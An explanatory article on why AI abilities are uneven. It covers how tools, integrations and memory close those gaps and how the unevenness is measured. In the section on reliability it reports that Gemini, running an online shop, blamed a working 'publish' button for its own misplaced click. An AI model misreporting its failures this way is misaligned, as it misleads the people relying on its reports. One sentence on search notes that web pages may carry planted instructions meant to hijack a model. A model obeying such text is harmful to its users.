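# How fast tools and integrations can close AI's uneven capability gaps

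## What are AI's uneven gaps, and when has a tool closed one?

Most widely used AI systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which also lets them answer questions, write software and analyse documents. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls their uneven abilities "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Jaggedness is always a comparison with people. Since individual people are uneven too, the paper uses a whole human group as the baseline. A model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the group would count as smooth, and the paper proposes an index of how far a model departs from that pattern. A gap is a task or ability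 at which an AI system falls below a stated human standard. The choice of standard matters because average adults and trained experts perform at very different levels.

Developers can cover some gaps without changing the model by giving it a calculator, a search engine or a connection to a company's files. Forecasters disagree about how much of the unevenness such additions can remove, and whether this will take months, years or decades.

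### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier", used to describe AI's uneven capabilities, comes from a field experiment on management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consulting staff. The study first circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, which was OpenAI's most capable model at the time but is now outdated.

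Every consultant first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training material on how to write instructions for it. Of the consultants, 385 worked on tasks that GPT-4 had handled well in pretests, and the other 373 worked on a problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless a person guided it. The tasks and the problem were meant to be similarly difficult for a human consultant.

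The 18 tasks inside the frontier were all about a new shoe for a neglected market, from first ideas to a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher. The consultants who had done worst on the baseline task improved the most.

In the task outside the frontier, the consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet and a set of interview notes. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but a careful reading of the notes overturned the answer it suggested. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the training. On average, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI. The evidence that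 the training made things worse is weaker, since the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent, including the wrong ones.

The researchers chose this single task because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the 19-point figure doesn't measure how often AI does harm. But the result shows that skilled people working in their own field could not tell where GPT-4's abilities ended.

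### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

In a more recent case, the missing pieces are easy to name. A systematic review gathers and evaluates all the relevant studies on a question under strict rules. In medicine, one typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, describes how GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, reproduced and updated an entire issue of twelve reviews from Cochrane, a leading producer of systematic reviews. This took two days, compared with roughly 12 work-years by the usual route. But the AI could not open supplementary files, where papers often put their detailed data, or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished results. Human reviewers routinely do both.

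The study behind this summary, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025), presents otto-SR, a system in which GPT-4.1 is only one part. According to the project page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts each paper's PDF into structured text, GPT-4.1 decides which papers belong in the review, and o3-mini-high extracts the data.

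Cao and colleagues first tested otto-SR against graduate-level researchers. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the review, compared with 81.7% for the humans. Both correctly excluded about 98% of the rest. On 4,495 data points from seven reviews, otto-SR extracted 93.1% accurately, compared with 79.7% for the humans. The paper's revised abstract adds a test of judging each study's risk of bias. Agreement with the reference judgements was very high on two standard checklists (0.98 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and lower on a third (0.74).

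otto-SR then processed the Cochrane issue itself, which had twelve reviews and 146,276 citations. It wrongly excluded no studies in the median review, and across all twelve it found 114 eligible studies, compared with the 64 the original authors had found. With the new data, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

The original and revised abstracts differ on how much the machine did alone. The original claimed "superhuman performance" and autonomous work in two days. The revised one drops all of these claims and says that two humans reviewed every discrepancy and verified the outputs behind the recalculated results. Neither version makes clear whether the two days include the human checking. *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* news report that attributes the speed to automating two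 laborious steps, so the two days and the 12 work-years probably do not cover the same work. Outsiders have had little chance to check the results because the paper appeared as a preprint, without peer review, and UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page by university librarians, lists the system as unreleased as of 2026.

Even on a cautious reading, the system matched or beat trained people at the parts of the job that look intellectually demanding, but it could not complete two routine tasks. Mollick says these account for less than 1% of the errors (a figure that neither abstract gives) and argues that they are still enough to rule out full automation.

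### The model and what surrounds it

Three terms help specify what otto-SR lacked. A tool is software or equipment that a model can call during a task, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that downloads a file. An integration is a working connection, with permissions, between an AI system and another system that holds data or takes actions, such as an email account from which the AI may write to strangers or a login to a journal's archive. A harness, also called a scaffold or an agent framework, is the program around the model that runs its tool calls, manages the text it receives and organises its steps. In otto-SR, the harness is whatever passes each paper from the converter to the screener to the extractor.

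The model layer is the trained model alone, and the system layer is the model together with its tools, integrations and harness. A gap can be open at one layer and closed at the other, and much disagreement about AI's weaknesses comes from people looking at different layers. Morris and colleagues measure the model layer and compare it with unaided humans. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since in practice both would have calculators and search engines.

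### Five kinds of gap

Whether a tool can help depends on what is missing.

Sometimes the gap is a missing ability, and the model fails even with everything it needs in front of it. The clearest present example is lasting learning. Language models do not permanently retain what they pick up on a new task, which Mollick counts as a major source of jaggedness. A tool can supply a missing ability when the model can hand over the whole operation. In arithmetic, the calculator returns the answer and the model only has to copy it. Learning is much harder to hand over. The model can reread a file of notes about what happened yesterday, but that is a poor substitute for a year of practice.

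The supplementary files are a case of missing access, since the model could read them if it had them. A librarian at Texas A&M University told The New Republic that commercial AI tools for literature searches give a false sense of completeness because they cannot get into all the databases, and the best databases are expensive. Tools and integrations can in principle close every gap of this kind, but somebody has to pay for the subscription and grant the permission.

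Missing context is a harder gap for tools to close. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes a colleague who manages grant money at Georgetown University. The colleague has to move between several awkward web portals, know which guidance documents are out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether that person prefers email or chat. None of this is extremely demanding intellectually. An integration could give an AI access to the portals and documents, but not to knowledge that nobody has written down. Toner also suspects that a system that mastered Georgetown's arrangements would be a one-off, and that the next institution would need its own.

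A system with poor reliability can do a task, but not every time. The New Republic reported in early 2026 that multiple studies have found AI review tools may select different papers and reach different results when given the same question on different occasions. Tools help when checking an answer takes less work than producing it, as when a programmer's automatic tests catch faulty code. They also add new ways to fail. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini model, which had the tool it needed but could not use it dependably. In a 2025 experiment, Gemini ran an online shop through an ordinary computer interface and reported that the "publish" button was broken, when in fact the button worked and Gemini had clicked in the wrong place.

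The last kind of gap is the lack of physical presence. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they do not quite work, and builds others. An event planner can do much of the job online but still gains from walking through the venue. Robots count as tools, but software can only do physical work where a suitable machine exists. Some materials research already runs in automated laboratories that mix and measure samples without a person.

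A slow process can be a bottleneck, a part of the work that limits the whole, without being a gap in anyone's ability. A clinical trial, for example, needs time to recruit and monitor patients however good the AI is.

The two tasks in the Cochrane study both seem to require access, but access is enough for only one of them. Opening a supplementary file takes a download and perhaps a login. Sending an email is just as easy to automate, but the author decides whether to reply. Young and Hopewell's Cochrane review, *Methods for obtaining unpublished data* (2021), found that email gets the highest response rate with the fewest attempts, but that contacting authors does not always succeed, particularly for older studies. An AI with an email account would also fail to get some replies. Since a gap is a shortfall against a human standard, though, the AI would only have to do as well as human reviewers,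 and nobody seems to know how well they do. Sinopoulou, Shah and colleagues note that reviewers usually need to contact authors, but that it is unclear how often they do.

### Three ways to close a gap

When people say a gap "has closed", they may mean that the model itself improved, that a tool now compensates for a weakness that is still there, or that someone rearranged the work so the weakness no longer matters.

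Presentation slides show the difference between working around a weak ability and repairing it. Mollick recounts that for some time OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude made slides by writing code that assembled a PowerPoint file, because they were good at code and AI-generated images were not good enough. This was a workaround, in which a strong ability or a tool substitutes for a weak one without improving it. Late in 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw a whole slide as a single picture with legible text. This was a repair, because the weak ability itself had improved. It had a drawback compared with the workaround, since users could not at first edit the pictures.

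The Cochrane study relied on rearranging the work so that the system did the screening and extraction and people dealt with the discrepancies. A more ambitious rearrangement would start with how papers are published. The otto-SR project page promotes machine-readable formats for scientific papers. If journals included every result in the article in such a format, much of the need for supplementary files would disappear without a new tool or a better model.

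How quickly a gap closes depends on which of these outcomes closes it. When a developer trains a better model, all its users get the improvement at about the same time. A tool takes some programming, which may be quick, but an integration also needs permission, which a developer has to get from one institution after another. People rearrange work only as fast as they are willing to change their jobs, rules and habits. In November 2025, Cochrane and three other review organisations issued joint guidance that holds reviewers responsible for whatever an AI tool produces. They also asked for rigorous testing before a tool becomes part of a review, which would still be necessary with a better model.

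Toner describes an exchange about how quickly AI will be adopted. One person says that adoption will be slow because workplaces must adapt their processes. Another replies that the delay will last only until the arrival of "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker does, so that nobody has to adapt anything. Both could be right, because the first is estimating how long workplaces will take to adapt and the second is estimating when such systems will arrive.

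When the supplementary-file gap in the Cochrane study closes likewise depends on what counts as a solution. If a human expert can open the files, the gap closed in 2025, during the study. If the system must fetch them unaided, the gap closes when someone builds the download tool and secures access to each journal's archive. If the model must do it without tools, the gap may never close, because a model with no connection to the archive cannot open a file there, however capable it becomes.

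## How is the unevenness measured, and is it shrinking?

If tools and better models are closing gaps like those in the Cochrane study, we might expect AI's abilities to become less uneven. To check this, researchers need a measure they can apply to successive models. Morris and colleagues propose one, the jaggedness index, but they work through only a small example and leave proper estimates to later research.

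### The jaggedness index

The researchers first put every test on the same human scale. For each test, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. The result, called a z-score, is 1 for a model one standard deviation above the human average and negative for a model below the average.

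They then clip the z-scores at a limit, C. With C = 3, a z-score of 7 counts as 3 and one of −5 counts as −3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman result could outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite value. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a high human percentile, such as the 99th (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1).

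The index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, z̄ is the average clipped score, and N is the number of tasks. J runs from 0 to C. A value of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on every task.

The worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

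| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. That distance is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives J values of 1.50 and 0.91. Both scores went up, but the puzzle score went up more, so J fell by about 0.6.

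Two tests can illustrate the method but cannot establish that Gemini's abilities became more even in general, and Morris and colleagues do not claim that they can. The human baselines also differ, since the AIME entrants are treated as experts while the puzzle baseline comes from a general population. The AIME also left Gemini little room to improve. Full marks would give a z-score of 2.50, only 0.21 above Gemini 3 Pro's, whereas full marks on the puzzles would give 1.57, which is 1.10 above its score there. The next model could therefore improve most easily on the puzzles, and improvement there lowers J.

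### How J can fall while the gaps stay open

Clipping can make J fall when nothing has become more even. Suppose a model begins three standard deviations above people at mathematics and exactly average at puzzles, and each new release improves by one standard deviation at both. With C = 3, the index behaves like this:

| Release | Mathematics | Puzzles | Mathematics after clipping | J without clipping | J |
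|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Third | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

The distance between the two abilities never changes, but J drops to zero because the index stops counting progress in mathematics after the first release. Whether this matters depends on what the index is for. An employer who wants to know if the system can do a person's job may not care how far above human level its mathematics is. Someone watching for dangerous capabilities would care a great deal, because they are looking for extreme strengths.

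J alone also can't show whether gaps have closed, because it measures how far a model's scores are from their own average, while a gap is a shortfall against a human standard. A model with z-scores of −0.5 and −2.5 has a J of 1.0. If the second score rises to −0.7, J falls to 0.1, but the model is still worse than the average person at both tasks. Conversely, a model that moves from −0.2 on both tasks to 0.1 and 2.9 closes both gaps, but its J rises from 0 to 1.4.

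In the Gemini example, a gap closed when the puzzle score rose from below the human average to above it. The evidence is in the individual scores, which Morris and colleagues call the jaggedness profile. The index can't show this, because it would have been the same if both models had scored three standard deviations lower on everything (ignoring clipping).

The choice of tasks also affects the measurement. Morris and colleagues consider lists of mental abilities, which usually have ten to twenty categories, and lists of practical skills, such as a European catalogue of about 14,000. A short list is easier to read, but each category is an average that can hide a serious weakness. They also consider weighting tasks by how people use AI, but the index would then change whenever usage did.

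### What one tool does to the index

The index compares the model layer with unaided people, but Morris and colleagues suggest measuring the system layer as well, because user interfaces and tools can change performance. Measuring the two layers separately also matters for tracking any trend over time.

A model with z-scores of 1 in reading, writing and coding, and −2 in arithmetic, has a J of 1.30. If a calculator raises its arithmetic z-score to 3, J falls only to 0.87, because arithmetic is now well above the other three abilities. But people have calculators too. If the human baseline also allows them, and the model with its calculator is only average, its arithmetic z-score is 0 and J is 0.43.

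All three figures describe the same trained model. A company that added the calculator between two releases could report that jaggedness had fallen by a third, and a reader might think the model itself had improved. One tool can have a large effect on a measure like this when the list of tasks is short. In a profile of 100 skills, the same calculator would barely change the result.

### Ten abilities, two models

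The best-known profile of this kind is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results, and adapts the tests for AI. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score.

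| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 improved on seven abilities and got worse at none. It scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the plot of a story from the day before or sticking to a user's preference over time without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers often work around this by feeding the model long records of earlier work.

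Whether GPT-5's profile is more even than GPT-4's depends on the measure. The standard deviation across the ten abilities rises from 2.7 points to 3.1, so GPT-5 is slightly more uneven in absolute terms. But its average score is more than twice as high, and the standard deviation falls from 99% of the average to 55%. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and a model that scores low on most abilities has less room to be uneven in absolute points.

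The scale also has a ceiling, which works much like clipping. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so no later model can score higher in those areas. As the weaker abilities improve, the spread between scores will tend to fall, even if models far surpass humans at mathematics.

*A Definition of AGI* warns that its total score can mislead. It argues that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and so recommends publishing the whole profile of scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the total is calculated, because a plain average lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. Fourati's measure averages the results from a range of means that penalise low scores increasingly heavily, from the ordinary mean through the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take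 the tenth root) to the stricter harmonic mean. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

These stricter figures are sensitive to a single score of zero. One zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A constant a thousand times smaller would give 8%. Fourati also imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except for a 30% score on memory storage. The plain average would rise by 3 points, while the geometric mean would jump to about 54%. Most of the apparent progress on a strict measure could therefore come from a modest improvement in one area.

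The website of *A Definition of AGI* gives results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and scores for its successors would be more useful. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, would do better inside an agent harness, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability. This is an informed guess, and it doesn't separate the model's abilities from the harness's. If the harness supplies the memory, the higher score measures the two together, and the model alone may remember no more than GPT-5 did.

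### Errors that users cannot see

Broad categories miss a kind of unevenness that users often run into, where a model answers one question correctly and a very similar one wrongly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers an economic model of this, in which all possible tasks lie along a line and the AI has the correct answer at scattered points. Between two of these points, it estimates answers by drawing a straight line from one to the other. The true answers follow a random path, so the expected error is close to zero near each point and largest in the middle of a gap. Users see only an average score and don't know where the points are.

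Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). The published average would mislead someone who considers spans over 6 metres unsafe. When the known points are scattered completely at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is twice what one would calculate from the average gap.

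In this model, scaling up the AI means adding known points everywhere at the same rate. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 metre and 4 metres, and the average span the walker experiences halves to 3.4 metres. The bridge is safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long spans. In the random version, the standard deviation of the gaps always equals their average, however many points the AI knows, so relative unevenness stays the same as errors shrink.

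This result follows from the assumption that new knowledge arrives at random. A developer who filled the longest gaps first would make coverage more regular, and Gans treats that as a separate kind of investment. The model therefore explains how benchmark averages could improve while surprising failures continue, but it isn't evidence that relative unevenness has stayed constant in practice. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't change the AI's knowledge, which is to show users the pylons so they can rely on the AI for the short spans and do the rest themselves.

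### What the measurements say about the trend

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) measure local unevenness in recent models. They generated 50 two-player betting games and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches. They then predicted each model's strength at every game from its results in the other 49, using five properties of the games, such as how much the best move depends on what happens later. They call the remaining error, after correcting for chance, the model's "local jaggedness". Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest player, scored 0.35. Qwen 3.5 scored 0.17, and the frontier models tested in April and May 2026 scored between 0.08 and 0.12.

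In these games, then, the stronger models were also more predictable. But this compares models at about the same time, and each model is rated only against other models, without a human baseline. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, joined in September, but in most games they faced only one opponent, so their values are too imprecise to extend the comparison.

Scientific brainstorming shows the opposite. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave 30 versions of language models 155 open-ended questions and counted how many different, sensible ideas each produced before it repeated itself or stopped making sense. The stronger models varied more from question to question, producing long lists for some and very short ones for others. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The count also has no upper limit, so a model that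 averages more than 30 ideas has far more room to vary than one that averages 10. The ten-ability profile has the same ambiguity, and a relative measure might again show the opposite trend.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) comes closer to showing a trend over time, as it tracks the balance between two or three public benchmark scores through successive releases. OpenAI's models moved steadily towards balance, Google's stayed stronger on reasoning, and DeepSeek's went from being stronger on one side to being stronger on the other over four releases. With so few benchmarks per model, the results are weak evidence about abilities in general, but they suggest there may be no single trend for the whole industry.

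New tests also make any trend harder to measure. In 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the visual puzzles in the Gemini example, released a much harder successor in which the AI has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of the time. Replacing the old puzzles with the new ones would have made almost any model look more uneven without any change in the model itself. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so the same swap would have had a much smaller effect.

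Gemini passed the human average on the older puzzles and GPT-5 raised seven of its ten scores, which is good evidence that particular gaps have closed. It does not show whether abilities as a whole are becoming more even. To answer that convincingly, researchers would need to test several generations of models on the same tasks against the same human baseline, and report results with and without tools separately. They would also need scores without a ceiling, because on any scale that stops near human level, measured unevenness will shrink as models approach the top.

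## How does a tool make up for a weakness, and where does it fail?

A language model by itself can only produce output such as text. It depends on the harness around it to open a file, run a program or send an email.

### One tool call, step by step

In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues ask AI systems questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. Suppose a user wants to know the average price of the electronics in it. Before the model starts, the harness adds a description of each available tool to the context, the text the model can read at one time. One description might be of a tool called "run_query", which searches the database and needs one input, a statement in the database language SQL. The model then writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and the SQL statement, instead of answering the user.

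The harness recognises the format, pauses the model and checks the request. If the request is valid and the model has permission, the harness sends the statement to the database. If the database returns 4999, for example, the harness adds this number to the context and the model continues from there. It may answer the user or write another request, perhaps to see how the table stores prices. An agent is a model that works through a task this way, one call after another, until it submits a result or reaches a limit. In this test, the limit is 15 exploratory queries per question.

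The model can go wrong by guessing the answer without calling the tool, picking the wrong tool, writing a faulty query or misreading the result. Misreading is easy here because the database stores electronics prices in whole cents and other prices in dollars. A model that reports $4,999 instead of $49.99 is wrong by a factor of 100, even though the tool worked correctly.

### Five remedies and how they break

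Code execution makes up for unreliable calculation. The model writes a short program, the harness runs it, and the result is exact however many numbers are involved. The model still has to turn the question into the right program. If the program crashes, the error message usually helps the model fix it, but a program that runs and calculates the wrong thing produces no error message. In the review database, the average price of a $49.99 gadget and a $20 book would come out at 2,509.50 if the program took the gadget's price in cents and the book's in dollars.

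Search gives the model facts it lacks, including events after its training ended. When the search covers a chosen collection of documents, developers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. The harness divides the documents into passages and adds the few closest to the question to the model's context. It measures closeness by shared words or by comparing lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The model still has to search for the right thing and judge the results. The closest passage is not always useful. For example, a question about this year's travel rules may bring up last year's, which use almost the same words. A web page may also contain instructions planted to hijack the model.

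Written notes stand in for lasting memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, distinguishes notes on what happened in one case ("The portal was down on Tuesday") from notes on what tends to hold across cases ("The portal is down on Tuesdays"). A general note is more useful if it is true but more harmful if it isn't. To write good notes, the model has to predict what a later session will need. Free-form notes also get harder to maintain as they pile up. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), they may go stale or repeat or contradict one another, and large collections are difficult to check.

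Screen control lets a model use software that has no programming interface, a set of commands that lets one program operate another. The harness takes a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at a certain position, and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot. The model has to read the screen accurately and notice when an action has failed. Gemini, which blamed a working "publish" button for its own misplaced click, could do neither reliably. Layouts also change without notice, which is less of a problem when software is controlled through a programming interface. Developers have responded by training models to control screens. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or use Excel. When such training succeeds, both the tool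 and the model have improved, and it is hard to say which of them closed the gap.

Checkers and helper agents address poor reliability. A checker may be a set of automatic tests or a second model that reviews the first one's work. Suppose a system gets 80 of every 100 answers right, and a checker approves all of those and catches 18 of the 20 mistakes. Of the 82 answers that pass, 98% are right. If the checker catches only 10 of the mistakes, 89% of the answers that pass are right. A second copy of the same model may be a weak checker because it is likely to miss what the first copy missed. Each helper agent does part of a task in its own context, which keeps the main agent's context short. But the main agent has to give each helper all the information that helper needs, and a mistake in one helper's report can spread to the final answer.

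Checkers can also reject good work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to sort loans into "Gold" and "Non-Gold" and count each group. The instructions did not say which group to list first, but the automatic grader required "Non-Gold" at the top. All 64 attempts failed, 16 by each of four versions of the agent. In every attempt the paper shows in detail, the row order caused the failure.

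### How a shared standard connects AI to other software

A tool that runs code can work in isolation, but most office work involves a person's or company's calendars, customer records and other systems. Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a system, so ten applications and 100 systems need 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each system needs one piece of software that follows it, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110. An eleventh application would then need one new piece of software instead of 100 new connectors. With only two applications and two systems, the total is four either way.

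The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024, is one such protocol. The AI application contains a client, and a program called a server provides access to each system, such as a calendar. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns the name, description and required inputs of each one. The harness puts this list into the model's context. The loop then runs as before, except that the client passes the model's request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

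Permissions apply at several points. A user or an administrator decides which servers to connect. The server may require a login, and the system behind it still applies its own rules about what that account can read or change. The application can also ask the user to approve each call. The protocol provides a common format for these steps, but it cannot ensure that users read a request before approving it.

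The arithmetic counts only pieces of software, but connecting an AI to an organisation takes other work too. A connector delivers data without explaining what it means. Asawa and colleagues deliberately gave their database obscure labels, such as a table called "g2_reviews" and a column called "vrf" that records whether a purchase was verified. Halfway through the test, they also renamed tables and reformatted columns, so an agent that had learned the old labels had to notice that they no longer applied.

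Access rights are a separate problem because the protocol can support broad or narrow rights, but somebody has to decide which to grant. An agent with all of an employee's rights can see and change far more than most tasks require, while an agent with very narrow rights will keep being denied access it needs.

No server can declare a tool for practice that nobody has documented, such as the Georgetown grant manager's knowledge of whom to ask for an exception. A new employee learns this on the job by trying things, asking colleagues and remembering the answers. An AI system needs a memory that lasts to do the same.

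### The dispute over memory

Memory is a hard weakness to make up for because using a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training sets. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that models have two enormous memories, the knowledge in their weights and the text in their context, but no pathway from context to weights. Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after training ends, would fill this gap.

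Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts and retrieval hide a model's weaknesses. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they can create a brittle illusion of general ability. Feeding a model long records of earlier work takes a lot of computation, can overload its attention, and does not work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, retrieval conceals two weaknesses. Models cannot reliably recall facts already in their weights, so developers let them look the facts up. Models also have no private record of experience that grows and changes over time, and searching a database is a poor substitute for one. The researchers suggest that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

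In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja (one of Hendrycks's co-authors) and Hiscott say that long contexts are not a practical substitute for memory over weeks or months. They say continual learning is the one missing ability that needs a breakthrough, though perhaps only one on the scale of the first reasoning models. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel also considers the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck that will last for years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it is a bottleneck.

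Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much context an agent needs to hold a record of its work, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. If the agent records its work as screenshots, 1 million tokens hold half an hour at most, 10 million hold about six hours, and eight months would take 10 billion. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work. That is far more manageable, but still 40 times as large as a context of 1 million tokens.

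*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent doesn't need to keep the whole record. It proposes that the model finish each task by writing very short notes, such as "this company prefers German", which stay in the context permanently, and detailed documentation, which it saves to disk and opens when needed. In the essay's example, the context holds 1 million tokens, and half of it is reserved for the current task. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the agent does ten tasks a day, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, the essay suggests, the developer may have released a new model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and continues the work.

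Notes get around the storage problem by relying on the model's judgement. In the example, a task that used 500,000 tokens leaves 1,000 tokens of notes in view. Everything else is in the documentation, which helps only if the model looks there in a later session. According to the essay, taking good notes is difficult because the model has to identify what information a fresh copy of itself would lack, and models have been poor at both writing and using notes. The essay presents training as a likely way to improve this, but describes its own training method as an untested sketch.

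Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with the essay partly because they are judging the model, while the essay is judging the system. But they also make different predictions about whether notes will remain effective in long and varied work, and experiments can test those predictions.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Asawa and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on six sequences of related problems, including the review database, sales forecasting and poker. They ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. Their measure, normalised gain, is the improvement from experience as a share of the room for improvement:

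gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached with the simplest method, keeping the full history in its context. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain was 18.2%. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which gained 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with a notepad. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as the full history.

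Asawa and colleagues conclude that the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results include exceptions. Mem0, which picks out memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4 (20.2%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than without one, though the difference is within the margin of error. Agents of all kinds tended to stick to early, mistaken beliefs about the database even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

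Full history has an obvious advantage when it fits in the context, as it often does with sequences of a few dozen problems. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where it fits less well. Agents work through linked sessions where later steps depend on earlier ones, such as choosing a television stand to fit a television they bought before. A single web search task can produce a record of more than 120,000 tokens. On these tasks, a small OpenAI model completed 6% with its full history and 28% with a simple keyword search over the same history. On the shopping tasks, neither retrieval nor the dedicated memory systems did better than the full history. No method succeeded on more than 20% of tasks on average, and none completed a single group travel plan. The models were small or are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what leading systems can do today, but they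 suggest that the best form of memory depends on how long the record is.

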